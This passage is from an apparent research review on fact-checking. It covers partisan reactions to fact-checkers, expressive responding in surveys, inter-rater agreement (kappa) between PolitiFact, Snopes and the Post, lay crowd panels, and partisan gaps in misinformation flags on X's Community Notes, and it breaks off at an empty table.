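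*The fact-checking dilemma* (Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 5,757 people during the campaign for Argentina's 2021 midterm elections. Respondents saw a verdict from the fact-checker Chequeado on a tweet that reflected badly on Alberto Fernández's government, so "True" suited opposition supporters and "False" suited government supporters. Some respondents rated Chequeado's quality and placed it on a scale from progressive to conservative before they saw the verdict, and others did so afterwards. Welcome verdicts raised Chequeado's quality rating and made respondents see it as closer to their own politics. Unwelcome verdicts also raised its quality rating but had no significant effect on where respondents placed it politically.

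An earlier version of the paper, from 2022, emphasised the cost to Chequeado's reputation, but that cost came from comparing unwelcome verdicts with welcome ones. The two versions differ less than they seem to, because even people who saw an unwelcome verdict gave Chequeado more stars than people who saw none. The researchers suspected that the topic explained part of this gain, since people may think better of a fact-checker for checking COVID-19 figures than for checking a politician. *La sustentabilidad del fact checking en tiempos de polarización* (Aruguete and Calvo, 2022), a related study, did find that unwelcome corrections made people see the fact-checker as politically further away, but only modestly.

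If these results hold elsewhere, a fact-checker could come to seem partisan without making any mistakes. When one party's politicians receive more false ratings, its supporters see fewer verdicts they welcome, so the fact-checker has fewer chances to seem close to them. Sharing may add to this effect. In the 2022 version, about 35 percent of government supporters said they would share the "False" verdict, compared with 20 percent of opposition supporters. One correct verdict probably does little harm, but no single experiment can show the effect of hundreds of them over several years.

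*The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies of fact-checks about abortion, a subject on which Americans are deeply divided. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and worsened their opinion of the politicians who had spread the false claims.

### How real the partisan gap in factual beliefs is

AP-NORC asked Americans whether political division came more from people having different beliefs about how to solve the country's problems or from people relying on different facts. In 2026, 54 percent chose different beliefs and 43 percent chose different facts, compared with 60 and 37 percent in 2019. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to blame different facts, by 52 percent to 36 percent.

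The headlines in Appel and colleagues' experiment give a more direct measure. The partisan gap in belief was 4 points for pro-Democratic headlines and 21 points for pro-Republican ones. But most people in both parties rejected both kinds, and the partisan gap over removing headlines was 35 points, larger than either gap in belief.

Surveys may also exaggerate the gap. Suppose unemployment fell last year under a president the respondent dislikes, and a pollster asks whether it rose. The respondent may know that it fell and still say that it rose, because the question feels like a chance to criticise the president. If so, a small reward for the correct answer should change what they say.

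In a 2015 study, Bullock and colleagues offered small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply. Prior, Sood and Khanna, also in 2015, gave people incentives to be accurate about economic conditions, and partisan bias fell there too. Both results suggest that a good part of the gap in ordinary polls is expressive responding, in which people give answers that favor their party rather than the answers they believe.

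Peterson and Iyengar (2021) also paid for correct answers, and let people look for information before they answered. The partisan gap narrowed a little, but much of it remained, and they came to the less comforting conclusion that most partisan disagreement was sincere.

One reason for the difference may be how each study dealt with people who didn't know the answer. Bullock and colleagues paid some respondents for saying "don't know" as well as for correct answers. People who don't know often guess, and partisans tend to guess whatever flatters their side. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of each party know the right answer to a question with two options, and that the right answer favours Democrats. If the other 70 percent guess, and three-quarters of them guess in their own party's favour, 82.5 percent of Democrats and 47.5 percent of Republicans will give the right answer.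 The survey will show a gap of 35 points even though the two parties know the same amount. If everyone who was guessing took the payment for "don't know" instead, the gap would disappear.

Paying only for correct answers wouldn't lead people to say "don't know", because a person who has no idea can still do no better than guess. Looking things up should help, but partisans often look in different places, and someone who sincerely trusts a source with the wrong figure will give the wrong answer however much they are paid. So Peterson and Iyengar's design probably left in place some beliefs that Bullock and colleagues' design would have turned into "don't know" answers, and it also let people confirm their mistakes.

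Roush and Sood (2023) reexamined how researchers measure these gaps and questioned whether they are as large as people assume. As the invented example shows, a wrong answer does not always reflect a false belief. A question that offers only two answers will tend to produce a larger gap than one that makes it easy to admit ignorance. This makes it hard to compare gaps measured with different kinds of question, or the amounts by which payment reduces them.

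Paying respondents for correct answers can make expressive responding look more common than it is. A person who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can collect the money by repeating the government's figure. The partisan gap will shrink, but this person hasn't changed their mind and wasn't expressing loyalty before. They were disputing the evidence, like the reader who distrusted police records in the example of the mayor. A payment too small to outweigh the pleasure of criticising the other party would make expressive responding look less common than it is.

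Researchers also disagree about whether paid answers matter more than unpaid ones. Appel and colleagues, who didn't pay their participants, noted that some scholars think unpaid answers capture how people evaluate claims and make decisions in the real world, where nobody pays them to be accurate. That is a fair point about voting or sharing posts, but it matters less for whether partisans disagree about the facts, because someone who knowingly says something false out of loyalty doesn't disagree about them.

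Experiments that pay for accuracy also need an answer key, since researchers have to decide which answers earn the money. Official statistics can provide one for questions about unemployment or the budget deficit. When payment narrows the partisan gap, it means that some people on both sides can predict the keyed answer, even if not all of them believe it. A developer who asks partisans to rate a chatbot's answers could also use payments to discourage insincere ratings given out of party loyalty, but only for questions that already have a key, which leaves out the hardest cases.

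## How often fact-checkers agree with each other and with lay panels

Official statistics can settle a question about unemployment, but not most of the claims politicians make. The obvious standard for those claims is a fact-checker's verdict, which is only usable if a second fact-checker would have reached roughly the same one. Researchers testing this have found anything from a kappa of 0.38 to a single conflict among 749 claims. Much of that spread exists because the teams defined agreement differently.

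### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two checkers rate the same 100 claims as true or false and agree on 90 of them. How impressive that is depends on how many claims they call false.

When two checkers agree on 90 of 100 claims, their kappa depends on how many claims each calls false. If each calls 90 false, random ratings in those proportions would agree on 82 claims on average, made up of 81 rated false by both (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and one rated true by both. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is 8/18, or 0.44. If each calls 50 false instead, chance agreement falls to 50 claims and kappa is 40/50, or 0.80.

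| | Each calls 90 claims false | Each calls 50 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Both say false | 85 | 45 |
| Both say true | 5 | 45 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Agreements expected from luck | 82 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Defenders of these checkers can correctly cite their 90 percent agreement, and critics their kappa of 0.44. The kappa is low because the checkers often disagree about which claims to clear, though they largely agree about which are false. Out of 100 claims, each checker calls 90 false and clears ten, but the other checker clears only about five of those ten.

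Fact-checkers work mostly on suspicious claims, which lowers kappa. Only 11 percent of the PolitiFact articles examined in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gave a rating of True or Mostly True.

### How often two fact-checkers check the same claim

Fact-checkers seldom check the same claims. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. Lee and colleagues reused her data on the 2016 presidential candidates and reported 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, with 77 matches. Those matches were 7 percent of PolitiFact's fact-checks but nearly a quarter of the Post's.

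Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, reported a far higher overlap of 77.4 percent. They took 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and that PolitiFact rated Half True or worse, and looked for each in the Post's records. The Post had tried to log every false or misleading thing Trump said in office, and its list had 30,573 entries. A list that long will include most of what another fact-checker picks, but it still lacked 116 of PolitiFact's 513 statements. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements, the researchers found 21 at FactCheck.org and 8 at Snopes. For Joe Biden's first 100 days, 6 of PolitiFact's 11 statements appeared on the Post's list, but 11 statements are too few to show whether the president's party makes a difference.

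Fact-checkers may also ask different questions about the same subject. *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) compared how PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had handled disputes over whether the climate is changing, how much influence racism has and what the national debt will lead to. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, the fact-checkers agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Marietta and colleagues concluded that these differences limit how useful fact-checks are to citizens trying to decide which version of a disputed reality to believe.

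The sample is only three subjects, which the researchers chose because people dispute them. Still, the pattern fits Uscinski's distinction between verifiable facts and claims about causes or the future. Thermometers can show whether the climate is changing, but claims about what the debt will do to the country are forecasts.

Most verdicts are never checked by a second fact-checker, so the agreement figures cover only a small share of the work and probably overstate agreement overall. A claim that two newsrooms pick independently is likely to be prominent and may well be blatantly false, which would make agreement easier. Such overlap may also become rarer. Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped in 2025 and only 10 started.

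### Disagreement in the middle of the scale

Lim first circulated her results in 2017, as a doctoral student at Stanford. Her abstract, which appeared in the economics blog post *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Marginal Revolution, 2017), reported a kappa of 0.52, which she called "much lower than what is acceptable for social scientific coding". That standard is meant for coders who train together on one set of written rules, which the Post and PolitiFact do not share. The usual form of kappa also counts a one-step difference as the same disagreement as a four-step difference, so it can understate how close two sets of ratings are on a five-step scale.

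The working paper also claimed that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings, which made headlines. Fact-checkers objected to how Lim had matched the scales. Poynter checked her tables and found no statement that one outlet had put at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom or one step above it. Lim had divided each scale into a true side and a false side, with Half True and Two Pinocchios on the true side, and counted ratings on different sides as opposites. In seven cases, these were neighbouring ratings. In four of them PolitiFact had said Mostly False and the Post had given Two Pinocchios, and in the other three PolitiFact had said Half True and the Post had given Three Pinocchios.

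PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter that the matching was too rigid, since Two Pinocchios might correspond to either Half True or Mostly False. Glenn Kessler of the Post said the line between two and three was fuzzy. They were right about the word "opposite", but their answer is a weaker defence of the ratings themselves, because Lim matched Two and Three Pinocchios to Half True and Mostly False, as the Post's own guide does. If the editors don't think that match holds, readers who rely on the guide will misread some verdicts.

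Lim's peer-reviewed version makes the narrower claim that the two fact-checkers did "fairly well on outright falsehoods or obvious truths" but agreed much less often on statements around Half True and Mostly False. She attributed this partly to politicians' ambiguous wording.

Markowitz and colleagues found the same pattern in Trump's statements. Across 109 statements, the correlation between the Post's Pinocchio counts and PolitiFact's ratings was 0.45, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but the Pinocchio counts for Half True statements looked random. Most differences were of one step, and six were of two. The Post's list left out statements with fewer than Two Pinocchios, and leaving out one end of a scale usually lowers a correlation.

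One of the larger differences concerned Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a golf course planned there was not built. PolitiFact rated the boast Half True, and the Post gave it Four Pinocchios. They differed over how much credit an exaggeration deserves for the small part that is true, and a third fact-checker with the same information could reasonably have chosen a rating in between.

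### Whether the verdicts ever contradict each other

Markowitz and colleagues also asked the simpler question of whether one fact-checker ever calls true what another calls false, and reported nearly complete agreement. Part of that agreement comes from the study's design. The Post's list contained only false or misleading statements, so every match with a PolitiFact "False" counted as agreement. If the Post had found one of those statements true, the statement would have been missing from the list, just like one the Post had never examined.

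Only the 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True could reveal a contradiction, and one of them was on the Post's list. The searches of Snopes and FactCheck.org found no contradictions, but they covered 21 distinct statements, which is compatible with a true conflict rate as high as about 13 percent. FactCheck.org also often drops claims that prove true, so it would rarely publish a verdict that contradicted a "False" from PolitiFact.

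The four researchers then rated ten of the statements themselves without looking at any published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. On the other two, one of them suspected the statement was false but thought the evidence too ambiguous to say so.

Lee and colleagues did a much larger study of two fact-checkers that both publish "true" verdicts. They collected 11,639 articles from Snopes, which began as a site for debunking internet rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact, all from January 2016 to August 2022. A program paired claims whose summaries shared enough distinctive words, matching 749 Snopes claims with PolitiFact ones. The ratings were identical in 521 of the pairs (69.6 percent). The researchers read the other 228 pairs by hand and sorted them by the reason for the difference.

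| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has a finer scale | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire, which PolitiFact lacks |
| The articles focus on different things | 59 | Whether Congress gave itself a 21 percent pay rise |
| The claims are not the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot (Snopes: True) and "only one person died" that day (PolitiFact: False) |
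| One article came out earlier | 13 | Whether the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack (Snopes: Unproven; PolitiFact, three days later: False) |
| The verdicts conflict | 1 | What Ben Carson wrote about voter fraud |

The congressional pay claim is an example of a difference in focus. Snopes rated it False because members' salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact also reported that salaries had not changed, but it rated the claim Mostly False. It saw a grain of truth in the claim because the 2022 spending bill had increased members' office budgets.

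Even the one conflict was over how to read a word. Carson, who ran for the Republican presidential nomination in 2016, wrote in a 2014 column that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. People later claimed he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes read "anyone" as referring to illegal immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought the word could cover any American and rated it Mostly False.

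### Whether the adjustment is fair

The researchers themselves made the adjustments that reduced 228 differences to one conflict. An undergraduate in their laboratory and the first author first sorted the differences, and the whole team then discussed disputed cases until everyone agreed. Some of their reasons for setting a difference aside are stronger than others.

Removing the 57 pairs of different claims is right, since the two verdicts about the Capitol riot don't contradict each other. Most of the 98 differences of scale aren't disagreements either. For example, Snopes can rate a photograph with a false caption Miscaptioned while PolitiFact rates it False. When PolitiFact's copy chief wrote up the study for Poynter (2023), a reader complained that fact-checkers had attacked Lim for comparing mismatched scales and were now celebrating a study that did the same. The complaint has some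 merit, but Snopes and PolitiFact share most of their labels, whereas no Pinocchio count has an agreed equivalent on PolitiFact's scale.

The 13 differences attributed to timing are harder to judge. New evidence can change a rating from Unproven to False within three days. But PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker, as it did with Harry Reid's charge about Romney's taxes, so it may rate a claim False when Snopes would still rate it Unproven. Where that happened, the cause was mainly a disagreement about how much evidence is enough, not the publication dates.

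The 59 differences of focus are disagreements about what a claim means or which part of it matters most. With the timing cases and the Carson case, there are 73 pairs in which two professional organisations chose different labels for the same claim and a better scale wouldn't resolve the difference. That is 10.5 percent of the 692 pairs left after excluding the mismatched claims.

The true share of real differences is probably a little higher, because nobody checked whether the 521 pairs with identical ratings were matched correctly. When Lee and colleagues tested their program on Lim's data, about a quarter of the pairs it made were wrong. A quarter of the 228 pairs with differing ratings (57) were also wrong. If the program erred as often among the identical ratings, about 130 of those pairs joined two separate claims that had the same rating, most often False. Removing those as well would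 raise the share to about 13 percent.

The adjusted figure is a fair measure of how often Snopes and PolitiFact disagree about what happened, which is almost never, but it is the wrong figure for anyone who wants to use the labels alone. Training a reward model on Snopes's verdicts would teach it that the pay claim is False, while training it on PolitiFact's would teach it that the claim has some truth in it.

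### When professionals rate the same list separately

Published fact-checks overlap only where two organisations happened to choose the same claim, and the second to publish has often read the first one's article. PolitiFact's article on DMX, for example, cited Snopes. A researcher can avoid both problems by giving several fact-checkers the same list of claims and having them work separately.

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to label 207 articles as true, misleading, false or "can't tell", spending up to half an hour on each. Facebook supplied the articles, which its systems had picked because they were about politics or health, looked likely to be false, or were spreading widely. All three fact-checkers chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles, two agreed on 42.0 percent,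 and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Kappa was 0.38.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett and colleagues had six fact-checkers from national media organisations rate new articles within 24 hours, and got a kappa of 0.42. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet, cited this study and one by Allen and colleagues as evidence of how little fact-checkers agree. Its writer, who admitted to not fully understanding the statistic, pointed out that 0.42 is "less than one-half", but kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so people can agree more than half the time and still have a kappa of 0.42. In the study by Allen and colleagues, any two of the fact-checkers chose the same label for 63 percent of the articles, and the reported kappa implies that chance would have produced about 41 percent.

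Even so, 63 percent is much lower than the adjusted agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact, probably for several reasons. Unlike a newsroom, the freelancers could not skip unclear articles. They had to rate whole articles, which may mix true and false statements, and choose between "misleading" and "false", a distinction on which careful people can easily disagree. They also worked alone, whereas PolitiFact's editors debate its ratings. Allen and colleagues discussed the first 20 articles with the freelancers and concluded that they disagreed because of their reasoning, not carelessness.

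The fact-checkers agreed less about political articles. On a finer numerical rating of accuracy, the correlation between them averaged 0.56 for the 109 political articles and 0.69 for the 98 non-political ones. Allen and colleagues warned against using one fact-checker's ratings as the ground truth for training machine-learning models, which they said researchers often do.

Average ratings were much more consistent than individual ones. The team repeated the exercise with four professional journalists, whose individual ratings correlated with one another at 0.67, close to the freelancers' 0.62. The journalists' average rating correlated with the freelancers' average at 0.81. An answer key written by one fact-checker would therefore change noticeably if someone else wrote it, while a key averaged over three or four would change much less.

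### Lay panels compared with fact-checkers

A lay panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can test Uscinski's suspicion that fact-checkers agree only because they share a political outlook.

Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans online and asked each to rate 20 of the 207 articles. Participants saw only the headline and opening sentences, and half also saw the publisher's name. They did no research and spent about 36 seconds on each article. Individual ratings were often wrong, but averaging them across politically balanced groups cancelled out much of the error. With publishers shown, the average rating from a panel of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.58, which was not significantly below the 0.62 average correlation between individual fact-checkers. For a panel of 22, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above that between individual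 fact-checkers.

The panel's rating was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is steadier than any one fact-checker's rating and so easier to correlate with. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the ratings of a fourth, equally good fact-checker would have correlated with that average at about 0.72. By this measure, a panel of 22 people reading headlines comes close to one professional but doesn't quite match them, which is still remarkable given that each person read for under a minute.

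The panels also did worse on the articles that divided the professionals, which seem to have been hard for everybody. The researchers compared articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true with articles they hadn't, and asked how often a panel of 26 would rate the true one higher. It did so 86 percent of the time when publishers were shown. The figure was at least 90 percent for articles on which the three fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 74 and 78 percent for the rest. If the professionals' verdicts had mainly reflected their politics, a balanced panel would have had little reason to do best on the articles where the professionals all agreed.

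Democrats' ratings were closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were, even for nonpolitical articles, so the panels do not show that the two parties see the articles alike. A balanced average can hide much of this difference, because one half of the panel may supply most of the signal while the other adds noise. Still, if Republicans had consistently rated articles the opposite way from Democrats, the two halves would have cancelled out and the balanced panels could not have tracked the fact-checkers. All-Democrat panels did not do significantly better than balanced ones. The sample was not nationally representative, so the size of the party difference is uncertain.

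A second team got less encouraging results on fresh news. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) had about 90 American adults and several professional fact-checkers evaluate each of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. The stories came from low-quality outlets, some left-leaning, some right-leaning and some with no clear slant. The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as the truth. Their benchmark was how often one fact-checker matched the most common answer of the others, which was 72.8 percent of the time.

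Two members of the team, Sanderson and Tucker, reported the panels' results separately in *A Modest Ox* (2021). Balanced panels that used their members' most common answer were right less than 63 percent of the time, and panels of politically knowledgeable people reached 64 percent. Machine-learning models that weighted people's answers raised the best panels to 68 percent, against a benchmark of 69.4 percent for the stories in that test. The fact-checkers had researched the stories only online, without calling anyone, so Sanderson and Tucker thought ordinary, slower fact-checking would have set a higher benchmark.

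They suggested three reasons why their panels did worse than those of Allen and colleagues. Some of Allen's articles came from mainstream publishers, which ordinary people judge better. Many were also months or years old, so the truth was already well established. Finally, Allen's participants read a headline and opening, while theirs received the full article, which can affect how well people judge it. Neither team varied these things one at a time, so we can't say how much each mattered. The age of the stories matters most for deciding which professional work a lay panel can replace. If people recognise an old false story partly because reporters and fact-checkers have already exposed it, the panel's success depends on the professionals' earlier work.

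Later reviews reach different conclusions about lay panels. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* is optimistic. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, a 2025 paper, summarizes recent experiments as showing that individual fact-checkers can be inconsistent and that fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts. *Community moderation and the new epistemology of fact checking on social media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that community efforts are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers.

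These positions conflict less than they seem to. The experiments mostly test whether a panel's average rating matches a professional verdict on an article it is given. Replacing professionals would also require someone to find evidence on new claims and explain it to readers, which a panel rating headlines doesn't do. Allen and colleagues themselves proposed lay panels as one part of a system that would also include machine learning and expert judgement.

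## Why more false ratings fall on one party

Fact-checkers mostly agree with each other about plain falsehoods, and politically balanced panels of laypeople mostly agree with them. But American fact-checkers give far more false ratings to Republicans than to Democrats. Critics attribute this to bias, saying that fact-checkers look harder for Republican falsehoods or judge them more harshly. Many misinformation researchers answer that Republicans share more false content, so even unbiased fact-checkers would give them more false ratings. Both explanations could be partly true.

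### The critics' counts

*PARTISAN TILT* (2025), by the conservative press-criticism blog NewsBusters, covers PolitiFact's ratings of named politicians and officials from June to October 2025. NewsBusters found that PolitiFact rated Republicans Mostly False or worse in 52 of 62 checks (84 percent) and Democrats in 4 of 21 (19 percent). Republicans received 13 Pants on Fire ratings, ten of them for Donald Trump, and Democrats received none. From January to October, Republicans were rated Mostly False or worse in 110 of 130 checks and Democrats in 13 of 45.

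Trump accounts for many of the checks of Republicans but little of the difference between the parties' rates of false ratings. He was the subject of 54 of the 130 checks, and 50 of those were rated on the false side. Of the 76 checks of other Republicans, 60, or 79 percent, were also rated on the false side.

Tim Graham, the blog's executive editor, compared PolitiFact's ratings of Joe Biden and Trump in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations* (2025). He reported that from January to late October 2021, Biden's first year in office, PolitiFact checked Biden 34 times and rated 14 of the claims on the false side. In the same months, it checked Trump, who was out of office, 24 times and rated 23 of the claims on the false side.

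PolitiFact checks the party in power more often, which fits with Biden drawing more checks than Trump in 2021 and Trump drawing far more than any Democrat in 2025. That habit doesn't explain why the two presidents' ratings were so different. PolitiFact has also told readers that it pays extra attention to people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements. This might explain the difference, but it also means the archive can't be used to measure how often each party misleads, because a newsroom that keeps going back to people who have misled before will collect a lot of their falsehoods.

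Graham's more specific complaint is that PolitiFact treats similar remarks unequally. He wrote that it rated Trump Pants on Fire for calling Kamala Harris a communist but never checks Democrats who call Trump a fascist. This complaint is about which claims PolitiFact chooses to check, which a tally of ratings doesn't test. Someone could test it by collecting comparable insults from both parties and seeing which ones PolitiFact checked.

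### What a count leaves out

Suppose Republicans make 200 false statements in a year and Democrats make 100, and fact-checkers examine one in five from each party. They will publish 40 false ratings for Republicans and 20 for Democrats. They could publish the same numbers if each party made 150 false statements but they examined Republicans' statements at twice the rate.

| Invented case | False statements (Republican / Democratic) | Share checked (Republican / Democratic) | False ratings (Republican / Democratic) |
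|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans make more false statements | 200 / 100 | 20% / 20% | 40 / 20 |
| Fact-checkers pick more Republican ones | 150 / 150 | 27% / 13% | 40 / 20 |

A reader sees only the last column. To tell the cases apart, you would need the number of false statements that nobody checked.

A newsroom could produce percentages such as NewsBusters' 84 and 19 even if the two parties were equally truthful, if it looked for Republican claims that sounded wrong and Democratic claims that readers wanted confirmed. Adding more years of ratings wouldn't remove this possible bias, because the same newsroom would have chosen those claims too.

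NewsBusters quotes Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, as saying that "there's just a lot more stretching the truth and lying coming from Republicans". He may be right, but he was responsible for selecting some of the claims that were checked, so his opinion can't settle whether the selection was fair.

### Letting ordinary people judge the news

Researchers can learn more by having someone other than fact-checkers judge what is false. In *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, Mosleh (2024) described a study that he and four colleagues had just published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 users from a pool of 100,000 who had shared election hashtags on Twitter in October 2020. Half had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a difference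 that conservatives could reasonably have found suspicious.

The researchers then looked at the news sites each group had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, and so did politically balanced groups of laypeople. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where co-author David Rand was then a professor, the result also held when Republican laypeople judged the quality of the news, so a liberal outlook among fact-checkers can't explain it.

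The study has other limits. It measured where people got their news, not how many false claims they made, and a site with a poor reputation sometimes publishes true stories. The researchers chose the 60 sites from lists of mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news, and somebody had to decide which sites belonged on each list. Rand also cautioned that politically active Twitter users don't represent Americans in general, and the study doesn't rule out some bias by Twitter.

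Rand argued more broadly that a neutral policy against low-quality information would still penalise conservatives more if they shared more of it. Likewise, a chatbot that corrected every false claim would contradict one party's supporters more often if they brought it more false claims. Counting its corrections by party would therefore be as poor a test of bias as counting PolitiFact's ratings.

### Who gets corrected on X

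Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied individual posts rather than news sites. They used Community Notes, where a note earns Helpful status only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful, so no professional fact-checker decides the outcome. They collected 218,382 English-language notes that users proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person followed, and used a language model to read the person's posts when the other methods conflicted or gave no answer.

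| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% |
| Proposed notes that earned Helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% |
| Number of Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

The paper's main result, in the last row, is that Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts flagged as misleading as Democrats did. (Renault and colleagues describe these as counts of posts, but the counts add up to the number of Helpful notes, so a post with two such notes probably counts twice.) The 2.3 is the product of two gaps: users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts, and each note was about 1.5 times as likely to be rated Helpful.

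The pattern also held outside politics. Among posts with Helpful notes, Republicans wrote 82 percent of those about health, 73 percent of those about politics and 64 percent of those about the economy. The higher success rate remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and the poster's prominence. The ratio depends somewhat on how they identified Republicans, falling to 2.1 with one method alone and to 1.7 with another.

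#### Who proposes the notes

Contributors are volunteers, and X publishes nothing about their politics. If most of them were Democrats, they might propose more notes on Republicans' posts regardless of what those posts said. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) summarises research in which contributors wrote more notes on Republicans' posts, while users who requested notes disproportionately chose Democrats' posts. *Request a Note* (2025) found that among posts with a requested note, Republicans' posts were more likely to get one. Which party's posts are flagged more therefore depends partly on who does the flagging, so the 60 to 40 split in proposed notes is poor evidence of which party misleads more.

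Renault and colleagues have a good answer, at least for the second gap. If Democrats had been adding lots of weak notes to Republicans' posts, the need for cross-party agreement should have filtered out many of them and narrowed the imbalance, but the imbalance widened.

But a note's success depends on how well it is written as well as on whether the post was misleading, so Democrats' posts would collect fewer Helpful notes if their critics wrote worse ones. If professional fact-checkers select claims unfairly, some of that unfairness could also pass into the notes that cite them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and found that American notes citing professional fact-checkers earned Helpful status 21.3 percent of the time, well above average. Left-leaning contributors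 wrote 60 percent of these notes. This can't account for much of the gap, though, because only 3.5 percent of all proposed notes cited a fact-checker.

#### Posts that people delete

Users often delete a post after a critical note appears on it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 33.4 percent of posts with a Helpful note had disappeared by the time they collected their data, compared with 15.1 percent of posts whose notes had not reached that status. X's public data give only a post's number, so researchers have to retrieve the post to find out who wrote it, which they can't do once it is gone.

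Among American posts that had a proposed note and had not been deleted, 12.9 percent of those by right-leaning users had received a Helpful note, compared with 8.3 percent of those by left-leaning users. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti warned that the gap might arise because left-leaning users delete more of their posts. Renault and colleagues presumably faced the same problem, since they also needed to identify who wrote the posts.

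For deletion alone to explain the observed gap, left-leaning users would have had to delete about half of their posts with Helpful notes and right-leaning users only about a fifth. This estimate assumes that both sides received Helpful notes at the same rate, that a third of posts with Helpful notes disappeared overall, and that other posts disappeared equally often on both sides. Such a difference is possible, but it is a big one to assume without evidence. If right-leaning users deleted more, the true gap would be larger than the observed one.

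#### The wrong baseline

Republicans might also receive more notes because they post more. To check this, Renault and colleagues sampled 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024 that contained the word "the". Democrats wrote more of these posts than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform and the Republican share rose.

This baseline covers all posts, including those that make no factual claims, but contributors concentrate on a few accounts. Worldwide, a thousand accounts received 35.8 percent of all proposed notes, and Musk's alone received more than 19,000. A fairer baseline would be widely read posts that make factual claims. If Republicans wrote 60 percent of those posts, it would be proportionate for them to receive 60 percent of proposed notes.

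The objection is weaker against the difference in success rates, which compares only posts that already had a note. Even if we ignore the gap in proposals, a note on a Republican's post is still about 1.5 times as likely to reach Helpful status as a note on a Democrat's.

#### Biases that both sides share

Requiring agreement across parties removes a bias only if the parties don't share it. X doesn't ask raters for their party, but the division its system infers from their ratings closely follows party in the United States. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the system's scale, and almost 95 percent of notes on Democratic members' posts fell on the other. A purely partisan complaint would therefore be unlikely to pass.

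A bias shared by both camps could still affect the ratings. People who volunteer to write sourced corrections, including the conservatives among them, may trust established newspapers more than their neighbours do. But contributors on the right tended to cite right-leaning news outlets, which is some evidence that the volunteers don't all rely on the same newspapers. The correlation between an outlet's slant and the position of the contributors who cited it was 0.74. We still don't know how closely right-leaning volunteers resemble Republicans in general.

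The same filter also limits which falsehoods the 2.3 ratio covers. In the United States, 39 percent of notes that mentioned scams, fraud or impersonation earned Helpful status, compared with 6 percent of notes that mentioned leading politicians or the parties. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Biden's posts, and 13 earned that status. Helpful notes therefore cover falsehoods plain enough for people on both sides to recognise, and miss many of the disputed statements by politicians that make up PolitiFact's archive.

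### Politicians, in America and elsewhere

Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, scored Twitter users by the PolitiFact ratings of the public figures they followed. Users who followed figures with worse ratings also shared news from lower-quality outlets, as judged by both fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople. This remained true after the researchers controlled for users' estimated ideology. If PolitiFact's ratings reflected little except party, they should have predicted almost nothing after that control. However, estimates of ideology are imprecise, so some of its influence probably remained.

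In *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022) collected tweets posted from January 2016 to March 2022 by members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments. For each link to an outside site, they looked up the site's score from NewsGuard, which rates news sites from 0 to 100, and treated sites scoring below 60 as untrustworthy.

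| Country | Links to untrustworthy sites, main party on the right | Links to untrustworthy sites, main party on the left |
|---|---|---|
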